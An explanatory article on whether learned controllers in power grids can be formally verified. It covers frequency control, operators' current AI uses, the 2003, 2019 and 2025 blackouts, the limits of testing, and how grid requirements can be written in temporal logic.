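# Formal verification of learned controllers in power grids and other critical networks

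## How a power grid is kept in balance, and where learned controllers come in

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a model of a system meets a precisely stated requirement in every case within a given set. Engineers have used it for decades on processor designs and railway signalling. A learned controller chooses actions using a rule, usually a neural network, that was trained on data or simulation rather than written by hand. Power grids already run on automatic controllers, nearly all of them hand-written, and researchers have proposed learned replacements for many of these. Whether anyone can prove enough about a replacement to let it run part of a grid depends first on what the existing controllers do.

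The main task in running a grid is balancing, which means keeping generation equal to demand from moment to moment. The wires store almost no energy, so any mismatch immediately affects the machines connected to them. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards for the continent's grids. Its *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) describes an interconnected grid as a single large machine, with all its generators turning in step. The speed of that machine is the grid frequency, nominally 60 hertz in North America and 50 hertz in Europe. A surplus of generation speeds the machine up, and a shortage slows it down. Frequency therefore measures the balance of the whole system, and a device can read it from the nearest socket, so the fastest controls need no communication links.

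Several layers of control act on the grid at different speeds. The table's time ranges for inertia, primary response, secondary control and redispatch come from NERC, which classes redispatch under "tertiary control".

| Layer | Time range | Measurement | What changes | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inertia | 0–12 seconds | None | Rotors give up or absorb energy | Nobody; it is physics |
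| Primary response | 10–60 seconds | Frequency at the unit itself | Output of that unit | A governor or inverter at each unit |
| Secondary control | 1–10 minutes | System frequency and flows to neighbouring areas | Set points of selected plants | A central computer, with a dispatcher watching |
| Redispatch and optimal power flow | 10 minutes to hours | Estimated state of the whole network | Plant output, sometimes the switching of lines | Operators, with optimisation software |
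| Day-ahead scheduling | The day before | Forecasts, plant availability, offers | Which plants will run | Scheduling or market software, under the operator's rules |
| Voltage control | Under a second to minutes | Voltage at one place | Reactive power, transformer taps | Local regulators; operators choose their targets |
| Protection | Milliseconds to seconds | Current, voltage or frequency at one place | Circuit breakers | A relay, with no human involved |

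### The first seconds after a loss

When a large power station suddenly disconnects, customers keep drawing the same power. For the first moments, the missing energy comes from the rotors of the remaining generators, which slow down as they supply it. *Inertia and the Power Grid*, a fact sheet from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), says this stored energy typically lasts a few seconds, long enough for the mechanical controls at other power stations to detect the failure and respond.

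A short calculation shows how fast the frequency falls. Treat all the rotors as one, with moment of inertia J and speed ω. Its kinetic energy is E = ½·J·ω², and that energy changes at a rate equal to the mechanical power going in minus the electrical power going out:

dE/dt = J·ω·(dω/dt) = P_in − P_out

Since J·ω² is 2·E, the factor J·ω equals 2·E/ω. Frequency is proportional to rotor speed, so dω/ω can give way to df/f. Near the nominal frequency f₀ this leaves

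(2·E/f₀)·(df/dt) = P_in − P_out

which is the swing equation in its simplest form. Just after the loss of an amount of generation ΔP, the right-hand side is −ΔP, and the frequency falls at an initial rate of

f₀·ΔP / (2·E)

Engineers call this the rate of change of frequency. If a 50 Hz system loses 1 GW of generation and has 150 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy left, the rate is 50 × 1 / (2 × 150), or about 0.17 Hz per second. With no response, the frequency would drop by half a hertz in about 3 seconds. (E excludes the energy in the failed plant's rotor, because the grid loses that too.) This deliberately simplified calculation assumes that the frequency is the same across the whole grid. It also ignores that many motors draw a little less power as they slow, which softens the fall.

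Stored energy is in the denominator, so halving it doubles the rate at which frequency falls. With 75 gigawatt-seconds, the same loss lowers the frequency by half a hertz in 1.5 seconds. Stored energy is gradually falling on many grids because wind turbines, solar panels and batteries connect through inverters, electronic converters that do not tie a spinning mass to the grid frequency. Inverters can imitate inertia by sensing and control, with what NERC calls varying degrees of success. Paul Denholm, an analyst at NREL, says in EE Power's *Putting a Spin on the Role of Inertia* that inverter-based resources lower the amount of inertia on a system but can also lower the amount it needs. An inverter can change its output much faster than a steam valve can open. How it uses that speed depends on its software, so as inverters spread, more of the grid's first response depends on a control rule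 that somebody has to choose.

### From primary response to the day-ahead schedule

The governor is the traditional controller for primary response. It measures the speed of its own generator and admits more steam or water in proportion to the shortfall. Engineers express the proportion as droop: the percentage change in frequency that would call for the unit's full output. NERC gives 5% as a typical setting, which is 3 Hz on a 60 Hz grid and would be 2.5 Hz on a 50 Hz one. A unit with rated power P_rated and droop R thus adds

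P_rated·(f₀ − f) / (R·f₀)

as far as its spare capacity allows. At 49.8 Hz each such unit contributes 8% of its rating, so making up for the lost gigawatt at that frequency takes 12.5 GW of responsive plant, all of it with that much room to spare. The formula also shows why primary response cannot finish the job. The extra output lasts only while the frequency is low, and if the frequency went back to 50 Hz the governors would withdraw it. Primary response therefore stops the fall and holds the frequency somewhere below nominal. In an example that NERC gives from the western United States and Canada, the lowest point came about 10 seconds after the loss.

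Secondary control brings the frequency back. Its usual form is automatic generation control (AGC), a program in the control centre that collects measurements every two to six seconds and sends raise or lower signals to selected plants. Most large grids contain several balancing areas, each responsible for its own supply and demand, and the program has to work out whether an imbalance is its own area's fault. It does so with a quantity called area control error. Leaving aside small corrections for metering and clock time, this is

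ACE = (actual net export − scheduled net export) − 10·B·(actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

where B, the frequency bias, is a negative number in megawatts per 0.1 Hz. NERC works an example. An area with a bias of −50 has scheduled an import of 300 MW, 310 MW is actually flowing in, and the frequency is 60.01 Hz. The first term is −10 MW and the second adds 5, so the error is −5 MW and the area should generate 5 MW more, even though the frequency is slightly high.

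The bias term stops neighbouring areas from cancelling each other's support. When one area loses a plant, governors in the next area push extra power across the border. A program that used only the border flow would treat this as over-delivery and cut it back. With a well-chosen B, the two terms cancel in the supporting area, its error stays near zero, and only the area that lost the plant makes a correction. Texas and Quebec each form a single balancing area with no synchronous neighbours, so they need to control only frequency.

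Over longer periods, operators must decide how much each plant should produce, weighing cost and keeping every line within its limits. NERC's *Frequency Response Standard Background Document* (2012) lists economic dispatch among its examples of tertiary control. The underlying calculation is optimal power flow (OPF), which finds the cheapest generator settings that respect the physics and limits of the grid. Operators run versions of it through the day. When a line is about to overload, they redispatch, ordering some plants to produce more and others less. A related calculation, unit commitment, determines a day ahead which plants will run, since a large thermal plant can take hours to start. This schedule also determines much of the inertia available the next day, because only spinning machines contribute any.

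Voltage control and protection work alongside balancing. Unlike frequency, voltage varies from place to place. Local regulators hold it near a target by changing reactive power, the part of the electrical flow that sustains electric and magnetic fields and does no net work. Protection relays open a circuit breaker when a measurement crosses a fixed threshold. Some relays measure frequency and, if it falls far enough, disconnect blocks of customers within seconds or less to protect the rest of the system.

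### Four roles for a trained model

Machine learning can be used in these layers in very different ways, which general talk of "AI in the grid" tends to conflate. A model may forecast demand, wind or the charge left in batteries. It may serve as a fast surrogate for an optimisation such as OPF, using a network trained on many solved cases to predict the answer to a new one in a fraction of the time. It may recommend actions to a human operator, who accepts or rejects them. Or it may perform direct closed-loop control, in which its output operates equipment that changes the grid, and the grid's new state becomes the model's next input, with no person approving each step.

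These roles differ in how much stands between a bad output and the physical system. A poor demand forecast leads to a poor schedule, which reserves and the faster control layers can usually compensate for. A conventional power-flow program can check a surrogate's answer before anyone uses it, and an operator can reject advice, though one who has seen many good suggestions may not check the next one carefully. In closed-loop control, an error affects the system immediately and feeds back into later decisions. A neural network can also change roles without any change to its weights. For example, an OPF surrogate becomes a controller if it sends its answers straight to the power stations.

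A learned controller can advise operators on redispatch and scheduling, where they have minutes or hours to decide. But when frequency has fallen half a hertz after 3 seconds, nobody has time to approve a battery's response. A learned controller used for primary response or fast voltage control therefore has to act without approval, so the question of proof arises most directly there.

Many proposed controllers come from reinforcement learning, which ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review by the operator of most of the Texas grid, defines as learning through trial and error from rewards or penalties. For a battery that supports frequency, the policy is a neural network that receives measurements, such as frequency, its rate of change and the battery's charge, and returns a power level. Training starts with arbitrary weights and a simulated grid. The network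 acts, the simulator computes how the grid responds, and a formula written by the designers scores each step, for example with a penalty that grows with the frequency deviation and with wear on the battery. After many simulated disturbances, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make actions that led to better total scores more likely, and the cycle repeats, often millions of times. The goal is to find weights θ that maximize the expected value of r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …, where each r is the score at one step and γ, slightly below 1, discounts later steps. Designers then usually freeze the weights, which makes the controller a fixed function from measurements to actions. Because training improves an average over simulated cases, a controller with a low average penalty can still perform very badly in a rare case.

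### What operators use in 2026

Grid operators and utilities routinely use trained models for forecasting. ERCOT has two tools that forecast, in real time, the charge in the system's batteries and the demand of large flexible loads. They cover the next two hours in five-minute steps, and the next day and week by the hour. They mostly average several conventional machine-learning models, and add a neural network for some extreme weather. In 2024, Hydro-Québec, which runs Quebec's grid, began using AI every day to forecast load, according to Verdict. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that New York utilities use AI to predict outages and electricity use. ERCOT also lists detecting errors in market prices among its deployed uses, but in its detailed description that tool is still in development, and a rule-based method is used in the meantime.

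Surrogates have made less progress. ERCOT says that its security-constrained OPF, the version that also allows for equipment failures, takes so much computing that ERCOT has to limit the studies it runs in real time. It says machine learning "may help", in a table of potential applications that it calls preliminary. The Electric Power Research Institute, or EPRI (2026), ran a competition from November 2025 to March 2026 for models that predict unit-commitment results, using data from the Irish power system, to find out whether AI could make such calculations more efficient and keep them accurate. Researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State have a model that predicts the state of a grid directly, without the usual iterative solution. R&D World's *As U.S. power demand surges, Brookhaven taps AWS* quotes the laboratory's Hendrik Hamann on speedups of up to 1,000-fold. That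 figure is the developer's own, and the model is meant for screening places where data centres could connect, a planning study whose results go to engineers. ERCOT's joint work with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which Walton (2026) describes in *Machine Learning Curves*, also concerns the planning of new connections.

Among the uses of learned systems on the grid, advising operators has advanced fastest. In 2025 the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid, began piloting a language-model tool that examines requests to take equipment out of service for maintenance. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan wrote for CAISO in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* that the tool's suggestions would stay advisory and that operators would make the final decision. Khuhro reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that the tool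 was in production by the middle of 2026. Each night it processes more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes, before human reviewers start work, and the reviewers still decide. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, the company that built the tool, and he gives no figure for the faulty requests it misses. Still, the tool is in daily use at a major grid operator, though it does not control any generators.

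Other advisory tools remain in laboratories or on trial. EPRI offers a program that sorts and explains control-room alarms, which anyone can test, and in 2026 it added basic suggested actions. The National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR, formerly NREL) is developing an assistant that combines a language model with a simulated copy of the grid. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025) presents it as support for operators' decisions. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) describes a related alarm tool from the same laboratory that runs on local computers. The project nearest to a learned controller in the strict sense is LF Energy's open-source *AINETUS*, whose contributors include the French and Dutch transmission operators RTE and TenneT. Its reinforcement-learning agents train in a grid simulator and propose ways for an operator to relieve overloaded lines, by switching connections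 or redispatching plants. LF Energy lists the project at its "sandbox" stage and includes voltage control among future uses.

Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission funds AI tools for managing grid operations and supporting operators in real time. Research funding is poor evidence of which tools control rooms use, because an award only shows what a government hopes for.

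None of these operators and laboratories describes a trained model that controls transmission grid equipment without a person in the loop. ERCOT's review lists frequency control as a possible use of reinforcement learning in the wider industry, but none of the candidate applications it lists for ERCOT itself involves direct control. Verdantix's *Market Insight*, a consultancy summary, also finds that adoption is growing in forecasting and planning but limited in real-time autonomous control. The clearest exceptions are on the customer's side of the meter, where RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes AI systems, in use in recent years, that adjust heating and cooling in commercial buildings by themselves. A mistake in one building makes its occupants uncomfortable, but the same mistake in many buildings at once would affect the grid.

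This picture may be incomplete, since no regulator has had a full list of AI uses. On 17 September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission ordered the state's electric, gas and water utilities to file, within 60 days, an inventory of every use of AI in their operations. Because the commission had to ask, any claim that a particular use does not exist calls for some caution. Utilities' own records may not settle the matter either. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand*, reports that uneven and unauditable outputs are holding back wider use, and cites an expert who says most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system did or why.

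The pressure to go further comes from how quickly demand can change. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is testing operator-support tools with Amazon Web Services in its own operations centre. According to the laboratory's account on AZoM, data centres can change their demand sharply within tens of milliseconds, which is far too fast for people to respond. For now, the laboratory's tools sort information so that a human can decide what to do. That helps in the minutes after such a change, but the change itself needs an automatic response.

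### Specification, verification and certificate

A specification is a statement of what a system must or must not do, precise enough for a proof or a program to check. For a bath with an overflow drain, "the water never reaches the rim" is a specification, but "the bath should be safe" is too vague to be one.

We can test whether a bath will overflow by running the taps in many different ways and watching the level. We can also use reasoning to show that it won't. Suppose the taps together deliver at most 15 litres a minute, and the overflow drains 20 once the water covers its opening. To reach the rim, the water would first have to rise past the top of that opening. But once the opening is covered, more water leaves than enters, so the level falls. Water that starts below the opening can therefore never reach the rim. This argument is a small example of formal verification. It covers every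 way of running the taps, including those no tester would think of.

The proof uses one height and one comparison, 15 against 20. Together they form a certificate, a mathematical object whose checked properties imply that the specification holds. Finding a certificate can take ingenuity or a lot of computing, but checking one is often much easier, and the person who checks it need not trust the person who found it. The proof applies to a real bath only if its description of the bath is accurate. It assumes that the drain is clear and that no one empties a bucket into the water.

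If a neural network controls the taps, the proof still holds, because it depends only on the most the taps can deliver. If larger taps can deliver 30 litres a minute, the proof fails. The bath may still be safe, but only if the network closes the taps in time whenever the level is high, and that has to be proved for every level the network could meet. Both cases arise with learned controllers on a grid. A cap on output may be enough to show that one small battery can do little harm, whatever its network computes. No such cap is available for a controller that sets the output of a large share of the plant on a system, so a safety proof has to cover the trained rule itself.

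## Why operators ask for proof and not only for testing

Operators already want evidence before new equipment connects to a grid, mostly simulation studies and commissioning tests. Nobody asks for a theorem about a steam governor. The argument for asking more of a learned controller runs as follows:

1. Failures of grid control are very costly, and they spread.
2. The states in which a controller could do most harm are rare, so training and test data contain few of them or none.
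3. Nobody can use a live grid for trial and error.
4. Fast control leaves no time for a person to step in.
5. Therefore test results alone cannot justify handing over control.

In *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, Dalrymple (2025) argues that controllers need proof as well as testing. He heads the British Safeguarded AI programme, which funds work on such proofs, so he is an advocate. In one of his examples, a controller passes tests for equipment failures in many kinds of weather, but fails when a transformer overheats in a heatwave just as cloud cuts solar output, a combination nobody had tested. He also distrusts repairs made after a failed test. For example, a rule that stops the controller from shutting down a plant when demand is high might later block a shutdown needed in an emergency.

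Researchers and funders push harder for mathematical proof than operators do. *Performance Verification of Machine Learning Models*, a grant proposal from the University of Vermont, states that the power industry had not yet used any method for verifying neural networks, as far as its author knew. Operators want assurance, and proof is one way to provide it, but how much it would add depends on how grids fail.

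### Three blackouts

These three blackouts did not involve learned controllers, but in each one automatic systems either broke or worked as designed and did not help.

On 14 August 2003 about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power. The US–Canada Power System Outage Task Force, in its final report of April 2004, traced the start to northern Ohio. At 14:14 the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, the local utility, stalled and gave no sign that it had. When the server running it failed, a backup server took over the stalled program and soon failed too. Between 15:05 and 15:41 three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and tripped, while operators who saw no alarms believed nothing was wrong. The wider cascade began just after 16:05 and lasted less than ten minutes. General Electric, which supplied the software, later found a race condition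 in which two processes could write to the same data at once, which sent the program into an endless loop.

Formal verification is good at catching this kind of error. A model checker, a program that explores every order in which concurrent processes can take their steps, can find a race that years of ordinary use never trigger. Working alarms would have given the operators about an hour to respond between the first of those line trips and the cascade. But a proof would not have kept the trees trimmed, and the task force also blamed FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its own system and weak support from the regional body that was supposed to oversee it. The Vermont proposal says the bug "drove" the blackout, to which it attributes 100 deaths, but the task force described the bug as one cause among several.

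In the British case, the loss of generation exceeded the reserve held to cover it. At 16:52 on 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line north of London, and protection relays cleared the fault normally. Within seconds, the Hornsea One offshore wind farm lost 737 MW, a steam turbine at the Little Barford gas plant lost 244 MW, and small generators on local networks lost about 500 MW. National Grid ESO, then the system operator, was holding about 1,000 MW of fast response, enough to cover the largest single loss it expected. That response had stopped the fall in frequency when a gas turbine at Little Barford lost another 210 MW. Frequency fell again, and at 48.8 Hz relays disconnected about 1.1 million customers. Power was back within 45 minutes, but some trains had shut themselves down and needed a technician to restart them. National Grid ESO's technical report set out the sequence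 that September, and the regulator Ofgem published its own findings in January 2020.

Hornsea's output fell because its voltage controller became unstable after the disturbance, and the owner then changed the software. Trying to prove the controller stable under that afternoon's network conditions would have exposed the fault. Without Hornsea, the loss before customers were cut off would have been about 950 MW, just inside the reserve. Some of the small generators, however, disconnected because their relays were set to trip when frequency changed faster than a fixed rate. Verifying those relays would not have kept the generators connected, because the relays worked as set. A proof that the reserve covered the largest single loss would also have been correct that afternoon, but it would not have helped because several generators were lost.

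The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 began with rising voltage. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the European grid operators' presentation of the official findings, describes a chain of causes. Voltage rises when lightly loaded lines produce more reactive power than the equipment around them absorbs. Many Spanish wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, so the reactive power they absorbed depended on the active power they generated, not on the voltage. When such a plant cut its output, it absorbed less reactive power, and the voltage rose. If the voltage rose far enough, protection equipment disconnected another plant, which then stopped absorbing reactive power too.

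Spain allowed the voltage on its 400 kV network to reach 435 kV, close to the level at which plants disconnect. Portugal's limit was 420 kV. Spanish operators could lower the voltage with shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, but they switched these by hand. They had taken some out of service earlier that day, when oscillations pulled the voltage down. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected, and the operators had no time to connect the rest. Granada lost 355 MW of generation at 12:32:57. Badajoz lost 727 MW at 12:33:16, and five provinces lost another 928 MW a second later. By 12:33:19 the peninsula's grid was falling out of step with the rest of Europe's.

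An automatic controller that switched reactors on a voltage measurement, with a proof that it would act within a few seconds, could have used the idle 42%, though it is uncertain whether that would have been enough. Spain had no automation of any kind for this switching, and ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary of the panel's findings, describes the recommended solutions as "already technologically deployable". Neither the plants at fixed power factor nor the automatic load shedding malfunctioned. The load shedding cut off customers as frequency fell, but it could not stop an overvoltage collapse, because cutting demand unloads lines, which tends to raise voltage further.

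Some conventional generators did not absorb the reactive power required of them, and many protection settings did not meet requirements. Proving a controller's design correct would not have caught either problem, because both came from how owners set and ran their plants.

### How well the premises hold

The 2025 Iberian collapse is strong evidence that failures can spread. An initial loss of 355 MW grew until all demand in mainland Spain and Portugal was lost, which the trade site Digital Substation puts at 25,638 MW and 5,900 MW respectively. Restoration took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the collapse lasted less than 90 seconds and left more than 50 million people without electricity. Most grid failures never spread, because reserves and relays contain them, as they contain many faults in communication networks. Even in 2025,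 the rest of Europe had no significant disturbance. The risk of spreading therefore matters most for a controller that controls a lot of equipment, or for one that runs in many copies, all making the same mistake at once.

Controllers can interact even when they are not copies of each other. RAND describes thousands of simulations in which researchers gradually raised the number of grid operators equipped with AI. The grid performed well at first, but its performance slipped once the share of operators with AI passed a certain point, because those without it could not make sense of the others' unexpected moves. This result comes from a working paper and applies to a simulated grid, but it gives a reason to doubt that a successful trial of one controller predicts how fifty will behave.

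The operating records of a well-run grid contain few emergencies. The National Energy System Operator (NESO) reports in its *Incentives BP3 End-Scheme Report* (2026) that in March 2026 Great Britain's grid frequency never strayed more than 0.3 Hz from 50 Hz for over a minute, and voltage never left its limits. NESO reports the same for July. Training data from either month would therefore include no such events. Records from before April 2025 would not have helped a controller handle the Iberian cascade either, because the expert panel calls it the first of its kind. Designers fill the gap with simulated emergencies, but the quality of the training then depends on the simulator and on which emergencies someone thought to include.

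Operators routinely try out new equipment on live grids, starting small, and ordinary disturbances test a battery every day. But operators cannot disconnect two gigawatts on purpose to see how the equipment copes. Reinforcement learning makes this problem worse, because an agent discovers that an action is bad by taking it.

In Spain, operators had 22 seconds to intervene between the first large trip and the loss of synchronism, less time than they needed to switch the reactors by hand. Researchers from ISO New England, Amazon and Arizona State University have trained an agent to make this kind of decision, choosing transformer taps and switching shunt equipment. According to the Vermont proposal, the question to settle before deploying the agent is whether it could ever cause a severe voltage violation. Operators in Ohio had plenty of time but no information, which shows that people with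 time to step in still depend on the software that informs them.

### What a clean test record can show

Suppose a controller fails in a fraction p of trials, and that the trials are independent. The chance that all of n trials succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean record, we can rule out with 95% confidence every value of p that would have made such a record less than 5% likely. The bound is where

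(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

and since ln 0.05 is very close to −3, this gives p ≈ 3/n. A thousand trials without a failure therefore show that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. They cannot show that it is zero.

The same reasoning applies to continuous operation. If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of T hours without one is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when T = 3/λ. Showing that the rate is below one per million hours therefore takes 3 million failure-free hours, or about 340 years. Even at that rate, a grid with 500 such controllers would have a failure roughly every twelve weeks. Dalrymple mentions that nuclear standards often require less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of dangerous failure per year, which by the same arithmetic would take 30,000 years to test.

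A thousand identical units could accumulate 3 million hours in about four months, but they would share the same software, grid and weather. If there were few disturbances in those months, all the units would have been tested under the same easy conditions. The formula assumes independence, so it would badly overstate how much the testing had shown. Retraining also changes the function the controller computes, so hours logged before it count only if there is some argument that the change is harmless.

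Simulation avoids the wait. A thousand processors, each running a grid model a thousand times faster than real time, can simulate 3 million hours of operation in three hours. Designers can also simulate emergencies much more often than they occur and then weight the results by their real frequency, but the weight for an event that has never happened is a guess. Simulation is most useful for finding failures, because even one plausible case in which the controller breaks a limit is worth knowing about, whatever its estimated probability.

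A long run of simulated successes is weaker evidence, because every run relies on the same model. If the model leaves something out, all 3 million hours leave it out. In rough terms,

P(failure) ≤ P(failure, if the simulator is right) + P(simulator is wrong in a way that matters)

and more runs shrink only the first term. An engineer who gives the second term a 1% chance cannot get the total bound below 1% by buying computing time. In Spain a simulator that used the required protection settings would have kept plants connected that in fact tripped. For the smallest generators, under 1 MW, the investigators had to estimate the losses even afterwards, and only one inverter company had reported trips.

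Formal verification also works on a model, so it does not reduce the second term. It can bring the first term to zero for every case in a stated set, including cases that random simulation would almost never draw. This is a real gain, but a smaller one than the phrase "provably safe" suggests.

### Objections and replies

Operators who ask for proof of a neural network hold it to a higher standard than the conventional controllers that run grids now, which hardly anyone has formally verified. The higher standard is partly justified because engineers can establish much of what a proof would show by understanding a simple controller. The droop rule of a governor, for example, is one line of algebra. An engineer can see that a lower frequency always calls for more power, and can work out on paper when the loop is stable. Nobody can do this by reading several thousand trained weights. This justification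 is much weaker when the conventional controller is modern inverter software, as Hornsea showed. If complexity is the reason for demanding proof, some hand-written controllers should face the same demand.

A second objection is that Europe went more than 20 years without a blackout as severe as the Iberian one by relying on reserves, relays, backup systems and staged trials rather than formal proofs. Backups help most when they fail independently of the system they back up. FirstEnergy's second server inherited the fault of the first, and a second copy of a neural network returns the same wrong answer as the original. A backup with a different and simpler design is less likely to share the original's faults. A small hand-written component that can overrule the learned one may do more for safety than trying to verify the whole network, and its properties are far easier to prove.

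The strongest objection to verification comes from the blackouts of 2019 and 2025, in which several automatic systems met inadequate requirements. Verification would have certified those systems and might have made people overconfident. Its defenders can answer that an attempt at proof sometimes exposes a bad requirement. Suppose someone had tried to prove that Spanish voltages would stay below the disconnection level after any sudden cut of 1,000 MW in solar output. With an accurate model, the attempt might well have failed and produced the sequence of events that broke the rule. In slides for Cambridge's Energy Policy Research Group, EPRG (2026), Bialek stresses that the voltage rise was not unexpected, and notes that only ten conventional plants were providing dynamic voltage support, few of them in the south. There was therefore reason to attempt such a proof, but someone would have had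 to think of it, because a proof assistant does not choose which properties to check.

Given these objections, the argument supports a narrower conclusion than its advocates sometimes claim. Testing alone does not justify giving a learned controller fast, unsupervised control over a large amount of equipment. For a small battery with a hard cap on its output, staged trials may well be enough.

### What caution costs

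If proof let operators run their grids with thinner margins, it could save money as well as prevent blackouts. NESO's *Balancing costs* explains that balancing costs arise when NESO pays providers for services that keep the system stable and within its limits. These payments came to £3,093 million in Great Britain in the year to March 2026, excluding winter contingency contracts. NESO put the bill for July 2026 alone at £302 million. Vedomosti's *Великобритания потратила более $753 млн на балансировку энергосистемы в октябре* (2026), a Russian newspaper's summary of a Bloomberg report, puts the October figure at more than £561 million.

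Dalrymple cites a bill of over £3 billion a year as a sign of how conservatively operators have to run the grid, but about 60% of it is due to thermal constraints, according to NESO's *June 2026 Monthly Balancing Cost Report* (2026). These arise when lines cannot carry power from where it is generated to where people need it, so the operator typically pays wind farms to turn off and gas plants to turn on. The National Audit Office's *Delays to electricity grid upgrades risk higher consumer bills* puts these constraint payments at £1.9 billion in 2025–26 and warns that they could reach £7.8 billion by 2030. The main remedy is more transmission capacity. Better control could help a little, since operators leave some capacity unused in case a line fails, and a trusted automatic response might let them use part of it.

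NESO spends less on measures that are closer to pure caution. In June 2026 it spent £34.3 million on running generators for voltage support and £8.0 million on inertia, together about 14% of that month's total. It also paid for reserve and frequency response. Some evidence suggests that careful analysis can safely reduce such spending. NESO says that reducing its inertia requirements saved £164 million in 2025–26, compared with the cost of the extra actions it would otherwise have taken. It did this by reassessing how much risk the system could carry, without using a learned controller.

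## Which grid requirements can be written as exact statements

A proof about a controller can only be as precise as the requirement it starts from. Britain's main rulebook for planning and running the transmission grid, NESO's *National Electricity Transmission System Security and Quality of Supply Standard* (2026), contains many numbers, but it is written for engineers, who can fill gaps with judgement. Bell (2026) observes in *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions*, a study for the regulator Ofgem, that the standard generally does not specify how to prove compliance and implicitly assumes good engineering practice. A program that checks a controller cannot rely on that practice, so someone has to write down the missing parts.

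Grid requirements take six logical forms: limits that must hold at every moment, least cost, recovery by a deadline, stability, security against every loss on a list, and the probability of a bad outcome. The form determines whether a checker needs a single state of the grid, a record over time, a list of faults or a probability distribution. Rules for routing and access in communication networks take much the same forms.

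### Limits and least cost

A limit has the form g(x(t)) ≤ 0 for every time t, where x is the state of the grid and g is the amount by which some quantity exceeds what is allowed. Limits on line loading, voltage and generator output all have this form. For example, with a few exceptions, voltage on British lines above 300 kV must lie between 95% and 105% of nominal before a fault and settle between 90% and 105% after one. It may reach 110% for up to 15 minutes after a listed fault, so the upper limit depends on the time since the fault.

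Optimal power flow collects the limits into one problem and adds a cost. In the AC version, which describes alternating current in full, the unknowns at each bus n (a point where lines, plants and customers connect) are the active and reactive generation Pg and Qg, the voltage V and its angle θ. With demand Pd and Qd and a cost c per unit of output, the problem is to minimise Σ cₙ·Pgₙ subject to

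Pgₙ − Pdₙ = Vₙ · Σₘ Vₘ·(Gₙₘ·cos θₙₘ + Bₙₘ·sin θₙₘ)

Qgₙ − Qdₙ = Vₙ · Σₘ Vₘ·(Gₙₘ·sin θₙₘ − Bₙₘ·cos θₙₘ)

Pg_min ≤ Pgₙ ≤ Pg_max, Qg_min ≤ Qgₙ ≤ Qg_max, V_min ≤ Vₙ ≤ V_max

|Iₙₘ| ≤ I_max on every line

The first two equations are the power balance, which requires any power a bus generates beyond its demand to flow out through its lines. G and B describe the electrical properties of those lines, and θₙₘ is the difference in voltage angle between buses n and m. The remaining constraints are limits on generators, voltages and line currents. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath et al., 2025) writes the same constraints using the real and imaginary parts of each voltage, which removes the sines and cosines.

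Anyone can check a proposed setting x against the constraints by putting in its values. Checking that x has the least cost is harder, because the claim covers every setting y that satisfies the constraints: cost(x) ≤ cost(y) for all such y. The AC problem is non-convex, so a solver can find a setting that no small change improves and still miss a cheaper one elsewhere. A more practical requirement is that the cost be within, say, 1% of a lower bound obtained from a simplified problem.

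All of this describes a grid that has already settled. Nothing in the equations above concerns the minute after a power station trips.

### Recovery by a deadline

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about behaviour over time. *Formal Controller Synthesis for Frequency Regulation Utilising Electric Vehicles* (2020) uses the basic version, linear temporal logic, in which □ψ means that ψ holds at all future times and ◇ψ that it holds at some future time. Linear temporal logic works with statements that are either true or false, but as *Synthesizing Voltage Ride-Through Controllers for Data Centers* (2026) points out, grid codes compare measured quantities with numerical thresholds and set deadlines, and signal temporal logic (STL) is designed to express both.

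An STL formula starts from inequalities such as f(t) − 49.5 ≥ 0 and combines them with "not", "and", "or" and operators that carry a time window. □[a,b] φ means that φ holds at every moment between a and b seconds from now, and ◇[a,b] φ that it holds at one of them at least. Every formula also has a robustness score ρ. Monir, Sadabadi and Soudjani (2025), in *Logic-based Resilience Computation of Power Systems Against Frequency Requirements*, define it recursively:

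- for an inequality g ≥ 0, ρ is the value of g
- for "not φ", ρ is −ρ(φ)
- for "φ and ψ", ρ is the smaller of the two scores, and for "φ or ψ" the larger
- for □[a,b] φ, ρ is the smallest score of φ in the window
- for ◇[a,b] φ, ρ is the largest score of φ in the window

A positive score means that the record satisfies the formula, a negative one that it breaks it, and the size is the margin.

The rule "if frequency leaves the band, it must return within 60 seconds" needs a band and a deadline. The May 2026 British standard gives the band, 49.5 to 50.5 Hz, as a limit on steady-state frequency, but no longer gives the deadline. Excursions outside the band need only be infrequent, and their length and depth must be what "ought to reasonably be considered as tolerable". The standard leaves the meaning of those words to the Frequency Risk and Control Report, which NESO revises and Ofgem approves.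 An older definition on NESO's website did require recovery within 60 seconds. Bell reads the recommendations in the 2025 report as containing no explicit 60-second requirement, although operating practice implies one. *Frequency quality defining parameters referred to in Article 127*, a table of values for Great Britain in legislation, contains both the band and the deadline. It gives one minute as the time to recover to within 0.5 Hz of nominal, and 15 minutes as the time to recover to within 0.2 Hz.

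Let b(t) = 0.5 − |f(t) − 50|, which is positive inside the band and negative outside it. Over a period of length T the rule is

□[0,T] ( b < 0 → ◇[0,60] b ≥ 0 )

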